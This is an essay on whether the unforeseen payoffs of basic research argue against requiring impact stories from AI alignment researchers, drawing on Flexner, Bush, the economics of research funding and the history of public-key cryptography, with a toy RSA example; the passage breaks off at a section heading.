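# Unforeseen payoffs of basic research and the demand for impact stories in AI alignment

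## What is the argument from unforeseen payoffs?

Basic research aims to understand something, whether or not a use is in view. Some of it later proved to have great practical value that the researchers never planned. Defenders of scientific freedom have long argued from this that funders should not make researchers explain the use of their work beforehand, because nobody can tell which work will turn out useful. The American educator Abraham Flexner gave a well-known early version of the argument. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a stricter one in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He argued that science advances by steps that nobody can predict, and that its practical benefits are "doubly unpredictable" because they are by-products of those steps. PBS's *Fostering the discoveries we can’t see coming* makes a similar case to a general audience for open research with no programmatic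 agenda.

The same argument now comes up in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Some funders and researchers in this field ask for an impact story (also called a theory of impact or theory of change), which explains, before the work is done, the steps by which it would lead to a stated benefit. For example, an impact story for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks (the trained mathematical systems behind modern AI), might be that researchers learn to read a model's internal states and use this skill to detect that a model is deceiving its users, and the developer then withholds that model. A sceptic can question each step. The sceptic can also ask about timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until AI systems match or exceed humans at most intellectual work, because a benefit that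 arrives after that point may be too late.

### The exchange on LessWrong

In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers use. They wanted more researchers to "backchain", or start from a desired outcome and work back to the actions that would produce it. Their desired outcome was delay, through longer timelines and through AI companies that worry more about catastrophe and have concrete safety measures to adopt. They recommended that roughly 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers work on this, and thought about 20 per cent already did.

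One commenter in the discussion defended curiosity against this way of choosing problems. The commenter read the historian of science Thomas Kuhn as saying that fields that go straight at practical questions usually make little progress. As an example, the commenter contrasted twentieth-century physicists, who built up a body of knowledge by asking very theoretical questions, with nutrition researchers, who ask what bears directly on how people eat and whose findings accumulate much less. The commenter also cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who got stuck trying to think of important problems and got going again by playing with the mathematics of physical problems. The commenter concluded that a good share of alignment researchers should follow their curiosity, especially if nobody yet sees a clear way to succeed.

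The commenter then conceded that virologists are much more curious about problems that suit the tools of molecular biology than about how viruses travel through the air, which matters a great deal in a pandemic, and that some do gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus new abilities, out of curiosity and without any practical plan. So the commenter proposed decent funding for harmless curiosity-driven research and a clear impact story for dangerous experiments. In alignment, the dangerous work would be work likely to make AI systems much more capable. The commenter also wanted some people to reason back from the goal and take on the problems that curiosity neglects.

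These examples are only illustrations, and the contrast between physics and nutrition could arise because diets are far harder to isolate and control than particles. The rule for dangerous work requires a funder to guess whether a result will raise capabilities, which is the kind of forecast that is impossible according to the argument from unforeseen payoffs. The virology concession, however, has a parallel within alignment. *The Field of AI Alignment* attributes much of the field's choice of problems to selection effects that favour people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things. If that is correct, researchers left to themselves will drift towards tractable problems, and demanding impact stories is one possible way to limit the drift.

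### Kinds of research

Curiosity-driven research is basic research chosen for its interest, without a practical use in mind. Use-inspired basic research also seeks fundamental understanding, but because a practical problem requires it. The philosophers Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, give the example of giant magnetoresistance, a large change in the electrical resistance of certain layered materials in a magnetic field. Industrial researchers studied it in the 1990s under considerable pressure to develop products, and they also produced new fundamental knowledge. A success for basic research is therefore not necessarily a success for curiosity-driven research. A goal-directed programme is research organised and funded to reach a stated practical end. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

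Bedessem and Ruphy distinguish serendipity, which means finding something valuable that one was not looking for, from the unforeseen application of a result. Lasers are an unforeseen application of quantum theory, since the physicists who worked out the theory found what they were looking for and other people later used it to make lasers. The discovery of the cancer drug cisplatin was serendipitous. Its discoverers were studying how an electric field affects bacterial growth, saw that the cells had stopped dividing, and traced the effect to a compound that had formed with platinum from their electrode.

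The distinction matters for impact stories because a researcher who makes a serendipitous discovery may have started with a good story about some other result. Such cases count against holding researchers to their story once the work has begun, but not against asking for one at the start. The journal version of the argument, *Scientific autonomy and the unpredictability of scientific inquiry* (2019), similarly argues that debate about science policy should move away from the freedom to set the research agenda and towards forms of organisation that keep research flexible.

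In the linear model, innovation proceeds from basic research to applied research, then to development and use. The lag is the time between a research result and its practical use.

### Three demands under one name

A funder may reject every project that lacks an impact story. A funder may also ask why its mix of projects, taken as a whole, should do good. Researchers may privately ask themselves why their own work should do good, with no money depending on the answer. People who argue about "theories of change" often fail to distinguish these three cases.

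The historical cases count most strongly against using impact stories as a gate, where work can't go ahead without one. Such a gate does harm if it would have stopped valuable work for which nobody could have written a true impact story. Without the gate, though, work would still have to be selected some other way. Polanyi wanted scientists to judge one another's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, and he accepted that their judgement would sometimes suppress unorthodox work of high merit. Something similar happens in alignment. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes a grantmaker who funded an alignment researcher and endorsed the way the researcher worked, but explicitly did not endorse the research direction, relying instead on trusted colleagues who were excited about it. Judging people instead of stories also leads to errors. Larsen and colleagues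 thought it fairly easy to say which junior alignment researchers are in the top 10 or 20 per cent, but extremely hard to say which of those will turn out exceptional.

A single case counts for very little against the portfolio question. A funder can truthfully say, "We support forty lines of undirected work because a few such lines usually pay off, and we do not know which." That is an impact story for the whole portfolio, though not for any one line, and only figures on how often such lines pay off could undermine that story. Funders can also profess openness to surprise and then fail to act on it. Vickers, a philosopher of science, found that a 2018 American strategy document on planets beyond the solar system named "expect the unexpected" as a general principle of the field and then, for 150 pages, based its decisions on what its authors expected. He thinks the investor's remedy, a balanced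 portfolio of low, medium and high risks, is sound for many sciences, but warns that the analogy with finance partly fails for exploratory work.

The cases would count against asking the question privately only if asking it spoils the work, as the LessWrong commenter believed it had for Feynman. Whether it does depends on researchers' psychology, and a list of unforeseen payoffs cannot settle that. Some researchers who do the most abstract work in alignment ask themselves the question. *How theory can help AI safety* comes from researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it pursues goals. They admit that it is very hard to see how a paper on category theory would change what programmers at OpenAI type. They still think it crucial to have at least some stories that run all the way to application, and to share them so that people can coordinate. Orthogonal,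 an organisation in the same area, starts with an "at least remotely plausible" story of how the world avoids catastrophe and works back from there.

### The five premises

To get from the history of science to the conclusion that alignment funders should drop the gate, one needs five premises.

1. *The unforeseeability premise*: nobody at the time could have given a true impact story for the work. A letter, lecture or grant application from the period that names the eventual use, and roughly the route to it, would refute this for the case in question.
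2. *The exclusion premise*: a demand for an impact story would have stopped or seriously delayed the work. This fails if the researchers could have offered some other story good enough to get through, if the work was so cheap that they would have done it anyway, or if another team was about to reach the same result.
3. *The frequency premise*: such work pays off often enough to justify its cost against the alternatives. A count of undirected projects, failures included, that showed a lower return than the same money earned elsewhere would refute it.
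4. *The target premise*: the payoffs fall in the area where they are wanted. Evidence that payoffs scatter widely over other fields would refute it for alignment, and so would evidence that they mostly make AI systems more capable and no safer.
5. *The time premise*: the payoffs arrive before they are needed. Typical lags longer than the time available would refute it.

Historians can test the unforeseeability and exclusion premises case by case, but testing the frequency premise requires statistics. The target and time premises can fail even if the argument is sound for science as a whole. A government that wants general prosperity can welcome a payoff in any field and in any decade, but an alignment funder wants one particular thing and may want it soon. Larsen and colleagues, for example, assumed that developers would probably build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human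 breadth of ability) within 5 to 15 years.

### Degrees of foresight

"Nobody saw it coming" can describe several different situations, and a story Polanyi tells shows how easily people confuse them. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had to say on a BBC programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although Einstein had published it forty years earlier. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation relating mass and energy.

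The broadcast is weak evidence for the unforeseeability premise. It shows only that two learned outsiders did not know of a use when the Manhattan Project was already building the bomb. Polanyi partly concedes this and rests his case on Einstein, who could not have had the bomb in mind when he began, because a dozen or more major discoveries were still needed before anyone could use relativity that way. The premise strictly requires a case like this, in which nobody imagined the use. The example is also awkward for anyone who speaks of payoffs, because the unforeseen use was a weapon.

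In other cases, researchers foresee the general use of their work but not the details. Bedessem and Ruphy describe radiotherapy in the first half of the twentieth century. Its pioneers wanted to treat cancer with X-rays but had no general model of how cancer arises, so they varied the dose, distance and frequency of sessions to see what worked. They could have told a funder what benefit they sought and what tool they would use, but very little about the steps in between. Whether such work meets a funder's demand for an impact story depends on how much detail the funder requires. An interpretability researcher who expects that understanding a network will help make it safe, but cannot yet say how, is in much the same position.

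In other cases, the researcher foresaw the use but other people didn't believe it. People often tell the history of mRNA vaccines this way. The researcher had a true impact story, so the premise that the payoff was unforeseeable is false, and the reviewers misjudged the story. It is not clear that dropping the demand for impact stories would have helped, because the same reviewers would have judged the same work by some other standard. Having several independent funders, any of whom could approve the work, might have helped more. The other two favourite examples, number theory before modern cryptography and bacterial immunity before genome editing, need to be sorted in the same way before anyone counts them as evidence.

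### Selection on outcome

Even if every famous case survives this sorting, the frequency premise would still lack support, because advocates picked the cases for their success. Ten successes are equally compatible with a history of twenty undirected projects, half of which paid off, and a history of twenty thousand, of which one in two thousand did. The scientists asked about their work are also selected for success, since physicists whose undirected research led to nothing useful are not asked. Bedessem and Ruphy, for example, quote the physicist Albert Fert, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on giant magnetoresistance and recalled that he had not begun with the storage capacity of hard drives in mind.

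Let *p* be the share of undirected projects that pay off, *v* the average value of a success, and *c* the cost of a project. The expected return per unit of money is then *pv/c*, and the frequency premise requires this to be at least as high as the return on the best alternative. A list of successes gives some idea of *v*, but none of *p* or of what the alternative would have returned.

For alignment, one must also multiply the return by the share *t* of payoffs that fall in the right area and the share *s* of those that arrive in time, which makes it *ptsv/c*. If one project in ten produced a payoff, one payoff in ten concerned alignment and one in four of those came soon enough, then one project in 400 would help. These figures are invented, and even a success rate of one in 400 could be worthwhile if the rare success were valuable enough. That value must be weighed against the researchers'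 time the projects take up. One reader of the buying-time essay, which Akash (2022) cross-posted to a second forum, estimated that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people working to make AI more capable. The LessWrong commenter argued that the number of available researchers does not show how many progress requires. That is true, but when researchers are scarce, more is lost each time one of them works on something that never helps.

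The argument also needs evidence that free science produces more surprises than research with a practical aim. Bedessem and Ruphy point out that defenders of free science usually assume this without argument. They think the reverse is true, because practical researchers work with less tightly controlled experiments and a greater variety of local models, which leaves more room for unplanned results. If they are right, someone could compile an equally impressive list of surprises from directed research.

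## What did Flexner claim, and how did the linear model of innovation fare?

Abraham Flexner was the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where scholars choose their own work. In his *Harper's* essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), he asked to what extent the pursuit of apparently useless knowledge produces useful things. He began with his conversation with the industrialist George Eastman, who meant to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects.

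### The conversation with Eastman

Flexner asked Eastman whom he considered the most useful worker in science, and Eastman at once named Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner answered that Marconi's share in radio was practically negligible. James Clerk Maxwell had done the mathematics of electromagnetism in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected electromagnetic waves in 1887 and 1888. Neither had cared whether his work was useful. Marconi supplied the last technical detail, mainly a receiving device that engineers had since almost entirely discarded, and Flexner thought Marconi "was inevitable". He told Eastman that most of the great discoveries that eventually benefited humanity came from people who wanted to satisfy their curiosity, not to be useful.

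The remark about inevitability casts doubt on the exclusion premise. If somebody was bound to build a radio once physicists knew about Hertz's waves, perhaps somebody was also bound to find the waves once Maxwell had published his equations. Flexner did not consider this, although later in the essay he compared science to the Mississippi, fed by countless streams, and warned against crediting any discovery wholly to one person. If so, a funder who turned Hertz away might have delayed radio by some years without preventing it.

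### The other examples

Flexner's best case is Paul Ehrlich, who as a medical student in Strasbourg neglected dissection and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was trying things out, and the professor left him alone. His experiments led to staining methods that let doctors tell bacteria apart and examine blood cells. Flexner also cites Michael Faraday's work on electricity, the non-Euclidean geometry that Einstein needed for relativity, and group theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that physicists later used to explain the spectra of atoms.

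Some of Flexner's examples fit his argument badly. The mathematicians who invented probability theory had a practical aim, which was to rationalise gambling. They failed, but insurers benefited from their work. The rayon industry learned to spin its fibre dry after the water supply failed in a French factory and the workmen noticed that spinning went better without water. Both payoffs were unforeseen, but they came from people trying to do something useful, which is where Bedessem and Ruphy would expect to find many such payoffs.

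Flexner also acknowledged that some scientists aimed at use and succeeded. Louis Pasteur worked on diseased grapevines and on brewing, and drew general theory from both. Ehrlich himself later looked for a treatment for syphilis and persisted until he had a drug, salvarsan. Frederick Banting's discovery of insulin was similar. Flexner argued that researchers with no practical concerns had by then accumulated enough knowledge for others to attack practical problems scientifically. This is plausible, but it means that the right amount of curiosity-driven research depends on how much usable knowledge a field already has.

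Flexner's history is imprecise in places. He dated Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction to 1841, but a reader's note on Fermat's Library, a site for annotated papers, suggests that he meant 1831. He also credited relativity with "infinite practical bearings". Six years later, Polanyi and Russell could not think of one during a radio broadcast.

### A defence of an institution

Flexner admitted that the freedom he wanted would shelter some "harmless cranks" and waste some money. He said the waste only looked prodigious, because all the waste in the development of bacteriology was negligible compared with the benefits. But he did not rest his case on those benefits. He wrote that he was not offering the practical results of Rutherford's or Einstein's curiosity as a justification for their work, and that a poem, a symphony and a new scientific fact all justify themselves. He hoped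 useless knowledge would go on having consequences, and then wrote, "Not for a moment, however, do we defend the Institute on that ground."

Flexner defended a place that gives people freedom, and he had little to say about how a funder should choose between projects. The Institute selected people strictly, admitting those its scholars judged worthy, and then left them alone. When a Harvard professor with a stipend asked what his duties were, Flexner told him that he had none, "only opportunities". Flexner also wanted the Institute to stay small, and said he was not criticising schools of engineering or law, where usefulness has to come first. An alignment funder who followed him closely would endow a few fellowships for exceptional people. The essay gives that funder no reason to drop impact stories from the rest of its grants.

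Later admirers have again emphasised the payoffs. The publisher describes the reissue, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner and Dijkgraaf, 2017), as an explanation of why useless science often leads to technological breakthroughs. In an excerpt from his companion essay published by the Institute for Advanced Study, Robbert Dijkgraaf, then the Institute's director, gives the World Wide Web as an example of an unpredictable benefit. It was first used to help thousands of particle physicists at CERN share information. The web did come from funding particle physics, but it was built to solve a practical problem and did not draw on any discovery about particles.

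### Bush's case for public money

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the American government's Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a report to the President, Bush (1945) proposed that the government support basic research in universities, colleges and research institutes after the war. He thought that progress on a broad front came from "the free play of free intellects" working on subjects of their own choice. This was close to Flexner's view, except that Bush justified basic research by its practical results. He called it "scientific capital", on which new products, jobs, medicines and weapons would draw.

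Bush's central argument was that although nobody can accurately predict the results of a particular investigation, "statistically it is certain" that some fraction of basic research will lead to highly useful discoveries. This is an impact story for a whole portfolio, but Bush didn't estimate the fraction and left it to later researchers to count the payoffs. He expected progress against heart disease, kidney disease and cancer to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects, and concluded that the country should develop the whole of medicine and its underlying sciences. That is a reasonable policy for a government with a broad purpose and plenty of time. But if he was right, money given to basic research will mostly not pay off where the donor hoped.

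Bush saw a role for the government in directed work. He credited official coordination with taking penicillin from the early laboratory stage to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken, and noted that the government had done this without dictating methods to the laboratories. He saw coordination as a way to speed up the development of discoveries that came from free inquiry.

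The fight over Bush's proposal was mostly about control. *The National Science Foundation*, a short history by the agency's historian, Mazuzan, describes a rival plan from Senator Harley Kilgore. Kilgore wanted an agency that funded applied as well as basic research, spread its money across the country and answered to elected politicians, while Bush wanted a board dominated by scientists. President Truman vetoed a bill along Bush's lines in 1947, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) was not founded until 1950. According to Mazuzan, the five-year debate was never about whether the government should support science.

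The new agency gave scientists less freedom than Flexner's members had. Applicants had to describe their planned research, procedures, facilities and budget, and outside reviewers judged the proposal chiefly on scientific merit. Scientists therefore needed a plan to get money, but they didn't need an impact story. Merit review is the most common alternative in practice to judging research by its expected use, but it can also turn away a researcher who, like the young Ehrlich, is only trying things out.

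### The linear model and its critics

Godin (2009), a historian of science statistics, found only a rudiment of the linear model in Bush's report, which is often named as the model's source. Bush claimed that basic research causes social and economic progress, but he set out no sequence of stages and no mechanism. The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, attributes the report's influence to two aphorisms. Many readers have taken the first, that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends", as a definition, which would exclude use-inspired basic research altogether. The second was that basic research is the pacemaker of technological progress. As Bush's plan for the agency foundered, its supporters relied increasingly on this general picture. Backhouse and Maas note that historians still disagree about whether the report affirmed the model.

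The historian David Edgerton goes further and argues that the model is largely a straw man. He titled one chapter "The linear model did not exist". In an article for *Times Higher Education*, he wrote that no academic would want to be seen advocating the model, yet the standard histories of innovation take it for granted, so scholars end up "arguing against clichés". But at least one important funder did state the model plainly. In its second annual report, quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*, the NSF described a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, and said that each stage depends on the one before. The NSF was also using the report to argue for its own kind of spending. Edgerton could still be right that few scholars ever defended the model, and his point about the histories matters more here. An account that starts with Maxwell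 and ends with a radio assumes the model, because it leaves out everything the engineers contributed along the way.

Godin attributes the model's long life to statistics. Governments count research spending under the headings of basic research, applied research and development, and people can easily read these headings as a series of steps. Only governments can afford to run such surveys year after year, which lets them impose their own picture of science. But accounting categories are not evidence that ideas move from one heading to the next. Bush was also not the only source of the headings. Godin traces concern with basic and applied research back to the beginning of the twentieth century, and in *The Linear Model of Innovation* he credits the economist Rupert Maclaurin with an early version of the full sequence in the 1940s and 1950s.

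Other critics dispute the model itself. The Cato Institute (2020), an American free-market think tank, holds that the evidence did not support it even in 1945. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued in "Saving Science" (2016) that science advances best when practical problems steer it. If he is right, research that ignores practical questions produces less knowledge as well as fewer uses. Flexner's own examples partly support him, since Pasteur developed general theory from his work on beer and grapevines. But Banting and Ehrlich could aim at a disease partly because of earlier, less practical research, so their successes do not show that steering would have worked equally well at that earlier stage. In Stokes's alternative to the linear model, one project can aim at both understanding and use.

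Margherita Balconi and her co-authors replied to the critics in *In defence of the linear model* (2010). They accept that some of the criticism is well grounded but think that much of it depends on loose interpretations of the model and on assumptions its defenders need not make. A modest version would hold that some inventions are impossible without earlier science, while allowing that others may begin outside the laboratory and that ideas can travel in both directions. Works in Progress reaches a similar position, treating science as a foundation for invention but with ideas often moving both ways. This version is hard to reject, and it implies that a society that stopped doing basic research would eventually be worse off, but it does not help a funder choose between two proposals when there is money for only one.

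### Why firms underinvest

The economic case for public funding does not depend on the linear model. Richard Nelson set it out in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), and Arrow generalised it in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Arrow treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Anyone who does buy it can copy it cheaply and pass it on. If a laboratory finds that a metal resists high heat, a rival can use that finding to test chemically related metals without paying. Research is also risky, and firms cannot insure against failure, because an insured firm would have less reason to succeed.

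In the notation used earlier, a project costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and is then worth *v* to society. Society expects to gain if *pv* is greater than *c*, but a firm that can capture only a share *a* of the value will pay for the project only if *apv* is greater than *c*. If research costs $1 million and has an expected benefit of $3 million, a firm that would capture a fifth of the benefit expects only $600,000 back. It therefore declines, even though the expected net gain to society is $2 million. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worse for more basic research.

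This justifies a subsidy, but it does not free the researcher from questions about impact. The subsidy is worth paying only where *pv* exceeds *c*, so a funder has to form some view about whether it does, at least for the portfolio as a whole. Arrow's remarks on insurance give another reason to ask about impact. He observed that any arrangement that takes risk away from people can weaken their incentives, and a grant with no conditions takes risk away from the researcher.

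Nelson also made a separate argument that is closer to Flexner's. He thought it rational to keep the goals of basic research loose because the work is so uncertain, and he expected researchers who could adapt as they went along to produce a higher payoff per dollar than those with closely defined goals. Like the cases of serendipity, this argument counts more against holding scientists to a detailed impact story than against asking them for a rough one.

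Economists have since qualified the theory. Firms do pay for some basic research, and AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, gives some of his reasons: a firm may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it, and may want to show government buyers that it is competent. Nelson's own retrospective, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, concedes that people patent some results of basic research, so inventors can capture more of the value than he had assumed. Trajtenberg reviewed the argument fifty years later and found its logic sound, but thought it left open how much underinvestment there is and what sort of research governments should promote, a question that impact stories are one attempt to answer.

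### Which premises Flexner argues for

Flexner argues at length that the uses of basic research are unforeseeable, but most of his evidence is about researchers' motives. He shows that Maxwell and Hertz did not care whether their work was useful, which does not establish that nobody could have foreseen a use for it.

Flexner mostly asserts that thinking about usefulness would have prevented these discoveries. He says that any suspicion of utility would have restricted Faraday's curiosity, and that the benefits of bacteriology could never have come if its founders had thought about use. Yet he names Pasteur as one of those founders and praises him for taking on practical problems. The closest he comes to evidence is the story of Ehrlich's professor, who could have sent Ehrlich back to his dissection but did not.

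Flexner's only evidence for the frequency premise is his comparison of the waste and the benefits of bacteriology, a single field chosen because it succeeded.

Flexner assumed the target premise, and he hardly needed to defend it for his purposes, since he counted a benefit to anyone as a benefit. He was less even-handed about harm. He credited Maxwell and Hertz with radio, but held that chemists were no more to blame for explosives and poison gas than for an earthquake. An alignment funder has to weigh the harmful by-products of research against the useful ones.

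Flexner also assumes the time premise. More than twenty years separate Maxwell's calculations from Hertz's experiments, but Flexner did not treat the delay as a drawback. He was willing to judge professional schools by what they contributed over "one or two hundred years".

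## Did pure number theory give us public-key cryptography?

Number theory is the study of whole numbers, above all the primes, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, or seemed likely to for many years. He was comforted that this left people like him with a clear conscience. The atomic bomb proved him wrong about relativity within five years. By 1973 a mathematician at a British intelligence agency had worked out how to protect secret messages with number theory. American academics soon found and published the same methods. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, their ideas now underlie most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet.

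Hardy agreed with Flexner that the best science needs no practical justification, but he expected far fewer practical payoffs. He thought only the dull and elementary parts of mathematics were useful, and he named Pierre de Fermat and Leonhard Euler among the mathematicians whose work was almost entirely useless. But he admitted that nobody had foreseen what physicists would do with matrices and groups, and that other subjects might also prove useful in time.

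### Agreeing on a secret over an open line

Two people who write to each other in an ordinary cipher must first share a key, a secret number that controls the scrambling. They can't send the key over the line they are trying to protect, so they need a courier or some other safe route. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, pointed out that this works badly in a large network, since *n* users form (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs and each pair may need its own key. A hundred users may need about five thousand keys, and a thousand users about half a million.

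At Stanford, Diffie and Hellman wanted each user to have two keys, one public and one private. Anyone could encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could decrypt it. This requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The function must also have a "trapdoor", a piece of secret information that makes reversing it easy. The same kind of function can be used for digital signatures. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

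In 1976 Diffie and Hellman had no good trapdoor function, but they had a way for two strangers to agree on a key. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the prime 23 and the number 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15 and sends Alice the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and both get a remainder of 2, which is their key, because each has in effect computed 5 to the power 6 × 15. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and has to recover one of the secret exponents. That takes a minute with numbers this small, but nobody knows a fast method for large ones.

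### RSA step by step

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a trapdoor function in 1977, called RSA after their initials.

1. She picks two primes, *p* = 61 and *q* = 53, and multiplies them to get *n* = 3233. Real primes have to be enormous.
2. She computes φ = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120.
3. She picks a number *e* that shares no factor with φ, here 17.
4. She finds a number *d* for which *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 on division by φ. Here *d* = 2753, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. Euclid's ancient algorithm for common divisors finds *d* quickly, but only for someone who knows φ.
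5. She publishes *n* and *e* and keeps everything else secret.

Bob wants to send the message *M* = 65. He raises it to the power *e* and keeps the remainder on division by *n*. He can square repeatedly and take the remainder each time, so he never has to write out 65¹⁷. 65² leaves 992, 65⁴ leaves 1232, 65⁸ leaves 1547 and 65¹⁶ leaves 789. Multiplying 789 by 65 gives 51,285, which leaves 2790, the number he sends. Alice raises 2790 to the power 2753, takes the remainder in the same way, and gets 65 back.

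Decryption works because of a theorem that Fermat stated for primes in the seventeenth century and Euler extended to other numbers in the eighteenth. If *M* and *n* have no common factor, then *M*ᵠ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *n*, where φ is how many numbers below *n* share no factor with it. For *n* = *pq*, φ is (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). To prove the theorem, we multiply each of those φ numbers by *M* and take the remainders on division by *n*. No two remainders can coincide, so they are the original numbers in some order and have the same product. That product also leaves the same remainder as *M*ᵠ times itself, so *M*ᵠ must leave a remainder of 1.

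Alice computes (*M*ᵉ)ᵈ = *M*ᵉᵈ. In the example, *ed* = 15 × 3120 + 1, so she gets (65³¹²⁰)¹⁵ × 65. By Euler's theorem, the bracketed term reduces to 1, which leaves 65. If *M* is a multiple of *p* or *q*, a slightly longer argument that treats the two primes separately gives the same result.

An eavesdropper could easily factor 3233 and use the factors to find φ and then *d*. For a 200-digit *n*, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman estimated in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* that factoring would take 3.8 billion years with the fastest method they knew, at a million steps a second. They could not prove that factoring is hard, or that an attacker has to factor *n* at all, but they argued that famous mathematicians had worked on factoring for three hundred years without finding a fast method, and that this had already partly "certified" their system.

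If that is right, generations of number theorists supplied a record of failure as well as a theorem, and nobody could have commissioned such a record in 1977. But the record was weaker evidence than it looked, because few of those mathematicians had a computer or any reason to care about 200-digit numbers. People made fast progress on the closely related problem behind the Stanford key exchange once they had a reason to work on it. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman thought that a prime of 200 binary digits would force an eavesdropper to perform about 10³⁰ operations. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) put the size needed for the same protection at about 1000 binary digits.

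### Who went looking, and for what

The British discovery came out of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, where James Ellis worked in the group that made codes for the government and the armed forces. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled that in the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the vast quantities of keys they needed. Like everyone else, he thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report in which an unknown engineer suggested that the recipient of a call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, although the speakers had shared no key. Ellis saw that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption.

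He wondered whether ordinary ciphers could work the same way, and one night in bed he found a proof that they could. His 1970 paper described the cipher as a set of impossibly large look-up tables and used no number theory. He wrote that his own number theory was weak, so he left it to others to find a practical function to replace the tables. Almost four years after the proof, Cocks (1973) supplied what is essentially RSA in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. Malcolm Williamson, another colleague, proposed a related scheme in January 1974 and later found the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman would publish. GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997.

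Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see their idea as a way to solve key management, and that digital signatures never occurred to them. Ellis's history contradicts him on key management, but Ellis wrote it years after the public discovery and had a stake in who got the credit. The summary of Cocks's 1973 note is better evidence. It says that the method avoids any sharing of "key lists, machine set-ups, pluggings", which is hard to read as anything but a reference to key management.

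At Stanford, too, the need came before the mathematics. Diffie wrote that public-key cryptography grew out of "two problems and a misunderstanding". The problems were how strangers could agree on a key and how anyone could sign a digital message. He and Hellman then collected candidate one-way functions. John Gill, a colleague in electrical engineering, suggested raising numbers to powers in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. From a chapter of a computer science textbook, Diffie picked the knapsack problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The computer scientist Donald Knuth suggested multiplying two primes. When the Stanford paper reached MIT in the autumn of 1976, Rivest began proposing systems and Adleman attacked them, while Shamir did some of both. After several months they found that "a simple piece of classical number theory" would work.

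All three groups could have told a funder exactly what they wanted and why, but some of the people around them still discouraged them. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a project on secure communication over insecure channels for a computer security course. The lecturer could not understand the proposal and asked for rewrites until Merkle dropped the course. In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002), Hellman recalled colleagues telling him he was crazy to compete with the National Security Agency, the US codemaking and codebreaking agency, which had spent heavily on the field for decades. After the Stanford paper came out, a reviewer, whom *Some Quotes* identifies as J. S. Joel, was "unconvinced" by its techniques. These people doubted that the work was feasible or could not follow it, but none of them objected that it lacked a use, so dropping the demand for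 impact stories would not have helped Merkle or Hellman.

### Could they have managed without number theory?

RSA needs Euler's theorem, Euclid's algorithm, a supply of large primes and a quick test for recognising them. Without Fermat and Euler, the MIT group would have lacked the theorem, but its proof takes only a paragraph, and people searching for a function of this kind might well have found it themselves. They seem less likely to have invented all of modular arithmetic and the habit of thinking in it. Ellis knew exactly what kind of function he wanted but could not find one, partly because he lacked that habit.

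Public-key cryptography could also be done without number theory. In Merkle's own method, Alice sends Bob a million small puzzles, each containing a key. Bob solves one and tells Alice which key he found without revealing the key itself. With the equipment Diffie assumed, Alice and Bob each need about a minute of computing, while an eavesdropper, who has to solve half the puzzles on average, needs about a year. Most secrets need protection for longer than that. Leslie Lamport suggested a way to sign messages with any one-way function, but signing made a message roughly a hundred times longer. Robert McEliece built a public-key system from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to protect signals from noise. His public keys were about a million bits long, compared with fewer than 700 bits for a 200-digit RSA modulus. The codes he chose are built from polynomials over finite fields, so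 his system still relied on pure algebra.

The knapsack system that Merkle built with Hellman looked like the best alternative. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break its simplest version, and Shamir collected in 1982. Merkle then offered $1000 for breaking a stronger version and had to pay two years later. In 1988 Diffie wrote that the systems that still seemed practical and secure were all closely related, and that the search for different ones had met with little success. On this evidence, somebody would have invented public-key cryptography without number theory, but it would have been clumsy for its first decade or more, perhaps too clumsy for most people to use.

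### Elliptic curves and the break of SIDH

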